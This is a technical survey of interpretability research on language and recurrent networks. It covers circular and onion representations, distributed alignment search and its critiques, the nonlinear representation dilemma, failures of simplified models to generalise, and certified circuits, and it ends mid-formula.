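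No single rotated axis can represent seven points spaced evenly around a unit circle, one for each day of the week. If a point's first coordinate is close to 1, its second must be close to 0, so the coordinates are not independent, and rotating the axes doesn't make them independent. Engels and colleagues measured this dependence in bits of mutual information, which is zero for independent quantities. For the days of the week in GPT-2, it was about 0.95 bits at the rotation that minimised it.

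Researchers found circular features by grouping sparse-autoencoder directions that pointed in similar ways and plotting the activations that each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. These three groups ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000 on a combined score for irreducibility. The larger model Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

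The team tested whether models use the circles by asking them 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar ones about months. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the day questions and 125 of the month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 and 10 correctly, so it can't use them for this task.

The researchers then edited the activation vector at the word "Monday". They fitted a plane in which the days lay on a circle, replaced the point for Monday with the point for another day, and set the rest of the vector to its average over all the questions. In the early layers, this changed the models' answers almost as much as replacing the whole vector with one from a question about the other day. It usually worked better than replacing the five largest principal components. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, by which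 point the models had copied the day to the last word of the question.

The team also placed the point at positions that no ordinary sentence produces, over a grid of angles and distances from the centre. Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle, as expected if the angle encodes the day. The activations for phrases such as "very late on Monday" lay between Monday's position and Tuesday's. These results are good evidence that the plane is enough to represent the day, but weaker evidence that nothing else represents it, because the researchers averaged away the rest of the vector to stop any backup route from interfering.

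A rotation can place the circle of such a feature on two axes, but it can't reduce them to one. There is also little reason to prefer one pair of axes within the plane to another, since pointing the first axis at Monday is no better than pointing it at Thursday. Engels and colleagues describe their features as linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional subspace, but not in the sense that they lie along a line. A readable basis would have to consist of blocks of axes, and the individual axes within a block would not be interpreted.

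Two directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary could span the circle's plane, but both would usually have to be active together, which the sparsity objective discourages. Engels and colleagues argue that the autoencoder will instead learn many directions around the circle and use the nearest one. Suppose the feature can take any angle on a circle of radius 1. With eight evenly spaced directions and one active at a time, the largest error is sin(180°/8) = 0.38. With 16 directions it is 0.20, and with 32 it is 0.10. Each doubling also doubles the number of apparent features, although the network still has only one circle.

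Grouping the directions recovers much of what they miss separately. When Engels and colleagues intervened at layer 8 of Mistral using a plane found by grouping, they changed the answers almost as strongly as with a circle fitted directly to the questions. The same plane also worked at layer 6, where the circle fitted at layer 8 failed. But they found few other interpretable features of this kind, and couldn't tell whether such features are uncommon, need more than two dimensions, or escaped their method.

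Some features curve through more than two dimensions. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the vectors GPT-2 uses to mark word positions form a helix, a curve like a coiled spring, with coordinates of the form (cos wt, sin wt, ct), where t is the position. The third coordinate alone would put the positions in order, but neighbouring positions might be too close together to tell apart. The first two coordinates separate neighbours clearly but repeat after every turn. A rotation can align the curve with three axes, and all three are needed to describe it.

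### Codes that use size instead of direction

One of the readers who discussed superposition under Baker's post proposed a different way to store two numbers in one. Suppose that either X or Y is present, never both, and that each can be positive or negative. The W = [1, −1] code no longer works, because the sign of h doesn't reveal which number it came from. The reader's solution was to shift the two far apart:

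Z = X + μ if X is present, and Z = Y − μ if Y is present,

where μ is much larger than any likely value of X or Y. With μ = 100, X = 1.3 becomes 101.3 and Y = −0.7 becomes −100.7. To decode, one checks the sign of Z and removes the shift.

This is a nonlinear code for X and Y, since doubling X doesn't double its contribution to Z. But adding a third feature s, equal to 1 when X is present and −1 when Y is, gives Z = X + Y + μs, which is a weighted sum. Elhage and colleagues also point out that one can often redescribe a nonlinear code as a linear one with more exotic features. They expected nonlinear codes to be inefficient for neural networks, and the reader who proposed this one knew of no practical network that used it.

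Two years later, *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) described a related code in trained networks. The networks were gated recurrent units trained to read up to nine random symbols and then repeat them. They read one symbol at a time and keep everything they have read in a single activation vector, the state. At each step, gates set how much of the old state to keep and how much new information to let in. In the smallest networks, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each symbol entered the state at a smaller scale than the one before.

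Suppose a network adds two symbols, a = (1, 0) at full size and b = (0, 1) at one tenth of its size.

| Sequence | State | Second symbol |
|---|---|---|
| a a | (1.1, 0) | a |
| a b | (1, 0.1) | b |
| b a | (0.1, 1) | a |
| b b | (0, 1.1) | b |

The larger coordinate gives the first symbol. Subtracting that symbol's vector leaves a small vector that points towards the second symbol. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because one has to peel off each layer to reach the next. A recurrent network can do this naturally, since it receives each symbol it produces as its next input.

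The second symbol has no axis of its own. All four states lie on one straight line, and the second symbol alternates a, b, a, b along it, so no linear map, including a rotation, can separate a from b with a threshold. A larger dictionary of directions doesn't help, because "a in first place" and "a in second place" point the same way and differ only in length. The state is still a weighted sum of symbol vectors, so the encoding is linear, but any description that identifies each item by its direction or reads it out with a linear map fails. Superposition and the circles of days don't cause this failure.

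The researchers tested which networks used such a code by changing symbols inside the state and checking whether the network then repeated the altered sequence. For the linear tests, they trained a rotation and assigned each rotated axis to at most one position, or to one pair of neighbouring positions. For the onion test, they learned a vector for each symbol and a scale for each position, then added the scaled difference between the new symbol's vector and the old one's. The table gives the share of successful changes.

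| Size of the state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, single positions | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Linear, pairs of positions | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Onion | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The single-position test was somewhat harder than the others because it changed about half the symbols at once. That can't explain why the pair test failed, since it changed one symbol at a time, as the onion test did. In a state of size 64, the onion test succeeded only 21% of the time without its position-dependent scales. A linear readout of the whole sequence failed on these states, and so did a small nonlinear network that had to produce all the symbols in one step.

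The two largest networks used separate linear subspaces for separate positions, with gates that shut sharply at different times. The onion test also worked on them, probably because its scales can imitate that pattern of gates, so passing the test doesn't by itself establish that a network uses an onion code. A shortage of space may produce onion codes. Thirty symbols in nine positions would need 270 distinguishable directions in a state of 64 dimensions, whereas the onion code needs only 30 directions at different sizes. Csordás and colleagues suggest that language models, which also have many more features than dimensions, could face a similar shortage, but they didn't test any transformer. The code also suits only tasks in which the items are read back in order, and numerical precision limits how many layers it can hold.

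Hobs suggested that some circuits may have no simple vector description. The onion code is a small, real example in which directions alone are not enough, but it can still be described briefly with one vector per symbol, a rule for the scales, and the instruction to subtract each symbol after reading it. Csordás and colleagues built a decoder along these lines that recovered the stored symbols with 98% accuracy.

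## Testing a learned rotation by intervening on the network

Engels and colleagues tested their circles of days by changing activations and checking whether the output changed as predicted. Csordás and colleagues tested their onion code the same way. This test can also guide the search for a rotation. Researchers name a quantity they expect the network to compute, then look for axes that carry it, rather than axes that make the Jacobian sparse or favour a few words.

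### Distributed alignment search

The best-known method of this kind is distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. It starts from a hypothesis in the form of a small program with named variables. One of their examples is a network that checks whether two inputs are both true, where 1 means true and 0 means false:

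h₁ = 0.940x₁ − 0.342x₂

h₂ = 0.342x₁ + 0.940x₂

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

A positive output means "true", and the network is right for all four possible inputs. The hypothesis is that it stores the two truth values separately and then combines them.

We can test whether h₁ stores the first truth value using a base input (0, 1) and a source input (1, 1). If the hypothesised program runs on the base but takes its first truth value from the source, it has two true values and answers "true". In the network, copying h₁ from the source gives h₁ = 0.598, while h₂ stays at 0.940. The output is −0.263, which means "false", so h₁ doesn't store the first truth value.

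The weights turn the input by 20 degrees. Turning (h₁, h₂) back by 20 degrees gives new coordinates equal to x₁ and x₂. If we copy the first of these from the source and then return to the neuron axes, the output is 0.079, or "true", as the program predicts. In general, a swap along a direction v of length 1 is

h_new = h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base)v.

Everything perpendicular to v keeps its base value. The method's score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the program's. In the example, swapping along the rotated axis gives a match for all 16 combinations of base and source, and swapping h₁ gives a match for all but the pair above. But 12 of the 16 would match even if the swap did nothing, so a high score means little without a baseline.

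In a larger network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) freezes the network's weights, carries out swaps on many pairs of inputs, and uses gradient descent to adjust the rotation until the outputs match the program's. Researchers must choose the layer and the number of coordinates to swap. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a variant, Boundless DAS, that also learns the number of coordinates.

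Geiger and colleagues' main test used a network that takes two pairs of objects and should answer "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, and (A, B, C, C) is false. One natural program compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. If the base is (A, A, B, B) and the source is (A, B, C, C), replacing the base's left-hand result with the source's should change the answer from true to false. The table gives the scores of three hypotheses in a network with 16 neurons per layer, where 0.50 is chance.

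| Variables in the hypothesis | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of both comparisons | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Result of the left comparison | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

These scores come from the best of three searches and were measured on the data used for fitting. Groups of unrotated neurons reached at most 0.73 for both comparisons in the first layer, so the rotation revealed structure that was not visible along the neuron axes.

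A perfect score does not establish what the chosen coordinates contain. In a language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another, Geiger and colleagues found a subspace that scored 1.00 for whether one word implies another, as "taxi" implies "car". But a further rotation within that subspace separated it almost perfectly into the identities of the two words, so the model may not have stored the relation between them at that point. The same check on the left comparison in the matching network scored only 0.51, which suggests that this network had stored the result of the comparison and discarded the objects.

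Geiger and colleagues also ran the search on untrained networks that performed at chance. They treated this as a check that the method can't build new behaviour out of random structure. The search failed in small networks, but its score rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. The rise is less reassuring, because it means that a search can exploit accidental directions in a large layer.

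### Activating an unused pathway

A swap changes the output only if the two inputs differ along the chosen direction and later layers respond to that difference. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) showed that a direction can get these two properties from unrelated parts of the network.

Suppose a layer has a label axis and a lever axis. Two inputs, the base and the source, differ along the label axis, but no later layer uses it. The lever axis controls the output, but its value is zero for both inputs. In (label, lever) coordinates, the base is (−1, 0) and the source is (1, 0).

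| What is swapped | New vector | Position of the lever |
|---|---|---|
| Label axis | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Lever axis | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Whole vector | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Diagonal (0.707, 0.707) | (0, 1) | 1 |

Along the diagonal, the base has coordinate −0.707 and the source has 0.707. Swapping this coordinate therefore adds 1.414 × (0.707, 0.707) = (1, 1) to the base, which moves the lever. Optimizing for changes in the output will select the diagonal, even though the network doesn't use the lever to tell these inputs apart. Makelov and colleagues call the label direction disconnected and the lever direction dormant. They call the result an interpretability illusion.

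Makelov and colleagues looked for real cases in GPT-2 small. When a text introduces Mary and John and then has John give something to someone, the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had found that the model tracks whether the repeated name came first or second. They learned one direction for this variable among the feed-forward neurons of layer 8 and another in the residual stream. They measured how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the original name and how often it flipped the prediction. A reduction above 100% means that the preference reversed on average.

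| What they swapped | Reduction in preference | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All the feed-forward neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction among those neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping a single direction among the feed-forward neurons had a larger effect than swapping all of them, just as in the small example. Removing the disconnected part of the direction also eliminated most of the effect. In the residual stream, most of the effect survived this removal, so Makelov and colleagues regard that direction as a genuine finding. They don't reject the method, but they want more evidence than a change in the output.

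Geiger co-authored both the published critique and a reply to its earlier preprint. In the reply, *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They consider a score of 4.2% a failure to find anything, since the model does the task correctly about 92% of the time. The reduction in preference can also exaggerate an effect. If the probability of the original name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the reduction is about 50% by this measure, though the prediction hasn't changed. In another experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues had learned each direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that many directions could pass such a test without working for any other fact.

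Their conceptual argument uses a network that copies a number x. Its hidden values are (x, 0, x) and its output is 2h₂ + h₃, so the signal passes through h₃. With a base of 1 and a source of 5, a swap along h₃ changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. But the output depends only on the component of the hidden values along (0, 2, 1). The correct direction, (0, 0, 1), therefore splits into a part along (0, 2, 1), which is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a disconnected part that doesn't affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Wu and colleagues calculate that a swap with only the first part gives 1.8, so a test that compares the two swaps would reject the correct direction.

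This calculation depends on the length of the part that the output reads, which is only 0.45. Wu and colleagues note that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales this part to length 1. The rescaled swap gives 5, which closes the gap, although Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to widen it. The rescaled test isn't informative here either, because it also accepts the misleading diagonal between h₁ and h₂. The network has only one output, so a swap along the one direction that the output reads always copies the source's answer.

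Activations vary with the inputs, and this variation need not be perpendicular to the directions that later layers ignore. Even a correct direction will therefore usually have some disconnected part. Wu and colleagues and Makelov and colleagues both expect such cases to be common, but they disagree about how to interpret them. For example, a swap along the diagonal turns (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1), which no input can produce. Wu and colleagues see such results as discoveries about the network's latent structure, including a second route by which it could copy a number. Makelov and colleagues want to know which route the network does use. Their concern seems more relevant to describing the network's ordinary behaviour, since h₂ is zero for every input.

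### Any algorithm in any network

Distributed alignment search usually restricts the map to an orthogonal matrix. The theory behind it, causal abstraction, requires only an invertible map between the network's activations and the coordinates that hold the program's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without such a restriction the test becomes trivial. For any algorithm and any network, some map gives a perfect score if five conditions hold:

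1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts and digital images are.
2. Different inputs give different activation vectors in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that produces it.
4. The algorithm's steps can be matched in order to groups of neurons in the network.
5. The network solves the task.

Condition 2 means an activation vector identifies its input exactly, so a sufficiently complicated map can place any function of the input on any coordinate. Condition 3 means that for every swapped combination, some activation vector produces the answer the algorithm requires. The map itself can therefore supply the whole algorithm. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. They show that, ignoring rounding, condition 2 almost certainly holds for untrained transformers, and they argue that the other conditions are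 reasonable in practice. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

Their experiments suggest that this is often possible. They repeated the matching-pairs test with a reversible neural network as the map. With orthogonal maps, the score fell in the third layer, as Geiger and colleagues had found, but with the nonlinear map it was close to perfect in every layer. On networks with random weights, the most complex maps still scored over 80%. The score stayed near 50% for one hypothesis, about the identity of the first object, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to a map that was too small.

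They also tried the task with the two names on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest never learned the task, yet nonlinear maps could align the algorithm with them. The maps also scored 100% on models of every size with random weights. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a map with eight layers scored nearly 100% throughout training. A model that can't do a task doesn't contain a working algorithm for it, so the map must have supplied much of the computation.

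These scores came from test data that the map hadn't seen during fitting. Sutter and colleagues find this puzzling, because the theorem describes overfitting and yet the maps generalised. The usual precaution of holding back some data therefore isn't enough. The maps did fail on test sentences with names absent from the fitting data, so they had learned something tied to particular names. The next section returns to a stricter test, which is whether a variable predicts behaviour on new inputs.

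### What a restriction to rotations assumes

The theorem doesn't apply if the map is limited to rotations, but the method then relies on the same assumption as Baker's search, that a network stores separate quantities along perpendicular directions. Copying a variable's coordinates leaves everything else unchanged only if that assumption holds. A low score may mean that the variable is absent or that the network stores it in another form.

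In the third layer of the matching network, rotations find neither comparison, while nonlinear maps find both. The scores fit two explanations. The network may already have merged the comparisons into its answer, in which case the nonlinear map recomputed them. Or it may still hold them in a form that no rotation can isolate, as in the onion code, a known example from small recurrent networks.

For language models, the evidence favours linear maps, though not decisively. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable nonlinearly. But most researchers have searched with linear tools, which would miss such a case. In the Pythia experiments, linear maps scored poorly on untrained models and improved as the largest model learned the task, as one would expect if they detected real structure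 in the model. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but can't turn it into a formal argument. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, a sign that they too can partly learn the task.

Relaxing the restriction even slightly causes problems. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) used a map that rotates the activation vector and then applies an arbitrary invertible linear map to two of the coordinates. They trained it to find a rule that English doesn't have, in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one. Swaps made with this map in Pythia-1B had effects that strongly matched the rule. The map had combined a direction that distinguishes the subject's gender with an unrelated direction that changes the verb's number.

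The label and lever axes show why stretching makes the test easier to pass. Suppose two inputs are a distance D apart along the label axis. If the swap direction makes an angle θ with that axis, the swap moves the lever by D · cos θ · sin θ, which is at most D/2. If that isn't enough to change the output, no rotation will pass the test. A general linear map doesn't have this limit, because it can measure the difference along one direction and add any multiple of it along another. A false pass is therefore harder to get with a rotation, but still possible, and Sutter and colleagues state a version of their theorem for rotations under stricter conditions.

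When processing ordinary sentences, the model uses the direction that controls the verb, unlike Makelov and colleagues' lever. This makes a false variable harder to detect, because the altered activation vector may resemble those that other ordinary sentences produce. By contrast, *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) concerns swaps that create vectors unlike those from ordinary inputs, which a researcher could try to screen for.

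Unlike the made-up grammar rule, a second case might mislead people. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens, and a benchmark for interpretability methods included the hypothesis that Llama-3.1-8B also computes this carry. Rotations couldn't find it. The slightly more general map did, and swaps made with it changed the answer by ten, as predicted. However, the direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer. The separating direction could also be made to change the answer by amounts other than ten, which no carry would do.

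Sutter and colleagues then deleted the two-dimensional subspace. Accuracy on two-digit sums fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random planes left it at 99.12% on average. The subspace was enough to control the answer, but accuracy hardly depended on it. The deletion isn't conclusive, because other parts of a model sometimes compensate for a missing one.

### Three mechanisms for one pronoun

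*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) shows that many algorithms can align with one network. A study of pronouns illustrates the problem in working language models. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, examined texts in which a technician goes by "they", a customer then goes by "she", and a final sentence leaves a gap for the technician's pronoun. Three mechanisms give three different answers:

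- Binding links the technician to the pronoun in the text and gives "they", which is correct.
- Recency repeats the last pronoun and gives "she".
- Stereotype follows the usual association with the occupation and gives "he".

The team used Boundless DAS to look for each mechanism in six models. In an initial search over layers, it recovered every mechanism in every model, with best scores between 0.60 and 1.00. Some of these scores were high partly because two mechanisms happened to predict the same pronoun. In Gemma-9B, the score for binding fell from 1.00 to 0.52 on data designed to isolate it. Isolating the mechanisms still didn't single one out. In Qwen-7B, the rotations for all three scored at least 0.93 on the same data.

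When the team tried each rotation on the data for the other mechanisms, recency was clearly distinct, but binding and stereotype largely overlapped. So the three successful searches had not found three fully separate parts of the model.

Trinley and colleagues estimated how much each mechanism contributes by fitting a simple formula to the models' pronoun probabilities. In the formula, each mechanism adds a learned weight to the pronoun it predicts, and the totals determine the probabilities. The researchers then refitted the formula with some mechanisms removed. The table compares the scores for these fits with the swap scores for binding on the data that isolates binding. A fit score of 1 means the formula's probabilities are identical to the models'.

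| Model | Swap score for binding | Fit with all three | Fit without binding | Fit with binding alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.75 | 0.970 | 0.974 | 0.949 |
| OLMo-1B | 0.79 | 0.995 | 0.994 | 0.908 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.75 | 0.961 | 0.961 | 0.884 |
| OLMo-13B | 0.76 | 0.953 | 0.975 | 0.959 |
| Gemma-9B | 0.52 | 0.958 | 0.957 | 0.874 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.93 | 0.915 | 0.915 | 0.700 |

In Qwen-7B, a rotation for binding could control the pronoun 93% of the time, yet the formula for the model's pronoun choices fitted just as well without binding. Recency and stereotype accounted for most of the pronoun choices across the models. Swapping the values in a subspace can therefore change a model's answer even when the model relies mainly on something else without intervention.

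The formula is weaker evidence than its fit suggests. Trinley and colleagues describe it as accounting for 91% to 99.5% of model behaviour across ten models, but the figure measures the similarity between two sets of probabilities, and even a poor guess can score high. If a model gives the three pronouns probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%, a guess of one third for each scores about 0.95. To fit the formula, the team swapped whole activation vectors without the learned rotations, so the fits don't measure the subspaces. Binding had only one adjustable weight, while recency and stereotype had three each. Dropping binding improved the fit in two of the models in the table. A formula with an extra weight can always match the simpler one by setting that weight to zero, so the fitting must have been imperfect, unless the team scored the formula on different data from the data used to fit it.

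More direct evidence came from disabling attention heads. Binding and stereotype seem to share a small group of heads that copy an occupation together with its pronoun. Disabling 11 such heads in OLMo-1B reduced accuracy from 94% to 16%, while disabling 11 random heads lowered it by about 7 points. In Qwen-7B, disabling a single head that copies recent words raised accuracy from 46% to 90% on the 50 test examples. The model could already find the right pronoun in most of these examples, but the copying head overrode it.

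## Whether a simplified description still fits the network on new inputs

The nonlinear maps that Sutter and colleagues fitted worked on held-out sentences but failed when the sentences contained new names. Simplified networks can fail in a similar way. In the earlier two-input example, the description "twice x₁" was nearly right while x₂ stayed near 1 and badly wrong when x₂ rose to 50. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) looked for such failures in trained transformers. They simplified one part of a network and compared the simplified version's answers with the original's on familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

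### Nested brackets in four dimensions

The main task was to close brackets in the right order. The training strings used 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. After ( [ { [ ] the next closing bracket has to be }, because { is the most recent bracket still open. A network can compute this by counting. The depth at any point is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones, so the depths in this string are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 3. The last opening bracket at the current depth of 3 was {.

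Friedman and colleagues trained transformers with two layers and one attention head in each. Roughly, the first layer seemed to estimate the depth at every position, and the second seemed to use it to find the matching bracket by comparing a query vector at the current position with key vectors at earlier ones. These vectors had 32 coordinates. They collected keys and queries from 1,000 training strings, rotated them onto their singular vectors, and kept only the first few coordinates, much as SliceGPT does with principal components.

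A simplified, four-dimensional version of the network reproduced nearly all the original's predictions on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. On strings with new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often gave a different answer. Anyone who studied only the simplified version would have underestimated how well the network generalises.

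One of the strongest axes recorded whether the depth was odd or even. When the simplified version attended to the wrong bracket, that bracket was usually an even number of places too early. In the example, a network that records only whether the depth is odd or even can't distinguish { at depth 3 from ( at depth 1. Friedman and colleagues suggest that such coarse information is often enough for easy strings, while harder ones require the exact depth.

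Almost any new string from the training source has a bracket pattern that was absent from the training set, because fifteen pairs of brackets can nest in about 9.7 million ways if depth is unlimited. The results for these ordinary strings were nearly identical to those for long strings with new patterns. The test with familiar patterns was the unusual one, and none of its strings was longer than 30 symbols. Length probably doesn't fully explain the difference in results, because the simplified version also did worse on new patterns of up to 32 symbols. The four-dimensional description failed even on typical strings from the training source.

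On strings nested more deeply than those in training, the original network closed about 75% of the brackets correctly. A version simplified to eight dimensions did poorly at depths of 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. One possible reason, based on plots of the keys and queries, is that the network uses extra directions for greater depths, and the simplification deleted them because they hardly varied in the training strings. At shallow depths, both versions made the same kind of mistake, attending two levels too high or too low. Beyond depth ten their mistakes differed, so the simplified version could explain the original's failures only at depths seen in training.

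### A simplification that did too well

Friedman and colleagues also tried a simplification that did not change the vectors. They replaced ordinary attention, which spreads its weight over many positions, with one-hot attention, which puts all of it on the position with the highest score. This version matched the original closely on every test except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate.

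For example, suppose the correct bracket, {, gets a weight of 0.4 and three earlier ( brackets get 0.2 each. The { has the highest weight, but the three ( brackets total 0.6, so the original may close with ). One-hot attention uses only the { and closes with }. The improvement was indeed largest at greater depths and where the original's strongest attention was already on the correct bracket.

The one-hot version would therefore lead a researcher to expect too much of the original. More varied data couldn't have prevented this, because the one-hot rule doesn't depend on data. It might help with the deleted dimensions, since strings with greater depths would have revealed some of the missing directions. But a method that ranks axes by variance will still delete a direction that matters for unfamiliar inputs if that direction accounts for little of the variation.

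### Code in unfamiliar languages

The researchers repeated the test on larger transformers that predicted the next character of computer code. These had four layers, with four heads in each. They were trained on Java functions and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The researchers simplified one attention head at a time and counted how often the prediction stayed the same, using only characters that the original model had predicted correctly.

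Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on the other languages. The worst case was a head in the last layer that appears to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. When Friedman and colleagues reduced this head's keys and queries from 64 dimensions to 16, the network kept 75% of its correct predictions for characters in repeated words in Java, but as few as 61% in an unfamiliar language. The gap between Java and the other languages was also large for closing brackets, but small for spaces and Java keywords, perhaps because nearby characters are usually enough to predict those.

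Some changes of inputs produced no gap. Agreement did not fall on Java functions nested more deeply than those in training, possibly because other clues in human-written code indicate which bracket comes next. In another task, networks translated instructions such as "turn thrice" into lists of commands. Simplified versions were as faithful on new combinations with the verb "jump" as on familiar instructions, but slightly less faithful on longer instructions. The researchers simplified only one component at a time in small models, so these results don't show how much error would build up from simplifying a whole circuit in a large model.

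### Predicting when a language model will be wrong

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, reached a more encouraging result. They asked whether a variable that controls a model's answers on familiar prompts can help to predict whether its answers to unfamiliar prompts are correct. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks:

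- Names: find the name that occurs only once in a sentence about two people.
- Prices: decide whether an item's price lies between two bounds.
- Countries: name the country that a city belongs to.
- Exams: answer multiple-choice questions on many subjects.
- Refusal: follow an instruction to show no knowledge of the Harry Potter books.

For each task, distributed alignment search found the variables of a small program taken from earlier research. In the names task, the variable records whether the answer is the first or the second name. The prompts were then changed in ways that left the task the same, such as by using Chinese names or a different currency symbol.

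Their main method is counterfactual simulation. Suppose the model answers a new names prompt with the first name, and we want to know whether that is correct. We copy the variable's value from the new prompt into the model while it processes an old prompt that we know it answers correctly. If the copied value works as expected, the model should now give the first name in the old prompt. We repeat this with other old prompts. The more often the answer follows the copied value, the more likely it is that the original answer is correct.

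Value probing, a method that takes less compute, trains a linear classifier to recognise the variable's possible values in the same subspace. When the classifier has low confidence in which value is present, the method predicts that the network's answer will be wrong.

Huang and colleagues compared these methods with the model's confidence (the probability it gives to its answer) and with a classifier trained to predict correctness from the activations at the last word of the prompt. Each score is the chance that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. The table shows results for one unfamiliar condition per task and uses the best of four ways of calculating confidence.

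| Task and change | Confidence | Classifier at last word | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names: Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Prices: new currency symbol | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Countries: prompt in another language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Exams: extra misleading option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Refusal: reworded request | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten unfamiliar conditions. Its advantage was large for names and prices, where researchers understand the mechanism well, and small for exams and refusal, where they know only part of it. On familiar price questions, the classifier at the last word did better than counterfactual simulation, scoring 0.955 against 0.907, but it fell to 0.627 when the currency symbol changed.

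An experiment with countries shows the same contrast more gradually. The prompt included two example cities from the same country. With Vietnamese cities, the model was right 89% of the time, and confidence and counterfactual simulation both scored about 0.93. With cities in Suriname, the model was right 72% of the time. Confidence scored at most 0.739, while counterfactual simulation still scored 0.931.

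Finding the right subspace wasn't enough. A classifier trained to predict correctness from the causal variables scored only 0.693 after the change of currency, and value probing scored 0.611 on Chinese names. The simulation's score also depended on how it compared outputs. The simplest version, which compares only the first tokens of the output, scored 0.624 on the new currency, about the same as confidence. A version that extracts the yes or no from the model's answer scored the 0.856 shown in the table.

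Variables that scored higher in swapping experiments also tended to better predict whether the model would answer correctly. But some variables in early layers controlled the answer almost perfectly and still predicted correctness badly. Huang and colleagues think the model computes these early variables correctly whether or not it goes on to give the right answer.

### Why both results can be right

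Friedman and colleagues kept the directions that varied a lot in familiar data and deleted the rest. Huang and colleagues instead chose directions that changed the answer. They deleted nothing, so when they copied a variable into another run, every other coordinate kept its ordinary value and all the later layers worked as usual. Their method can therefore benefit from parts of the network that the small program doesn't include.

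A simplified bracket network has to reproduce each of the original network's answers, including the particular wrong bracket it would choose, whereas counterfactual simulation only has to predict whether the answer is likely to be right. It predicts an error when the small program stops describing the model. A description that fails on some new inputs can therefore still be useful if we can detect the failure.

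However, the method has to run the model on each new prompt. It can check answers the model has already given, but it doesn't let someone predict how the model will handle a new currency just by reading the small program. Friedman and colleagues tested something closer to such a prediction, although they too had to run the simplified network to get its answers.

### What Certified Circuits certifies

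Researchers can also simplify a network to a circuit by deleting all the neurons or connections that seem irrelevant to a task, rather than deleting directions. What they delete depends on the examples they use, and changing a few examples can produce a different circuit. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical guarantee against this.

For an image classifier, the certification procedure starts with 50 photographs of one class, such as crocodiles. In each of 1,000 runs, it deletes each of the 50 photographs with probability 0.6 and searches for a circuit using those that remain. A neuron enters the certified circuit only if the results show, with high statistical confidence, that more than 95% of such searches would include it.

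The guarantee follows from a short calculation. Any one photograph is missing from 60% of the searches, so replacing it can affect at most the other 40%. A neuron with 95% of the votes would keep at least 55%, which is still a majority. Two replacements can affect up to 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the searches, and the majority is no longer safe. In general, with a deletion probability p and a voting threshold τ, the guarantee covers r changes as long as

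pʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ.

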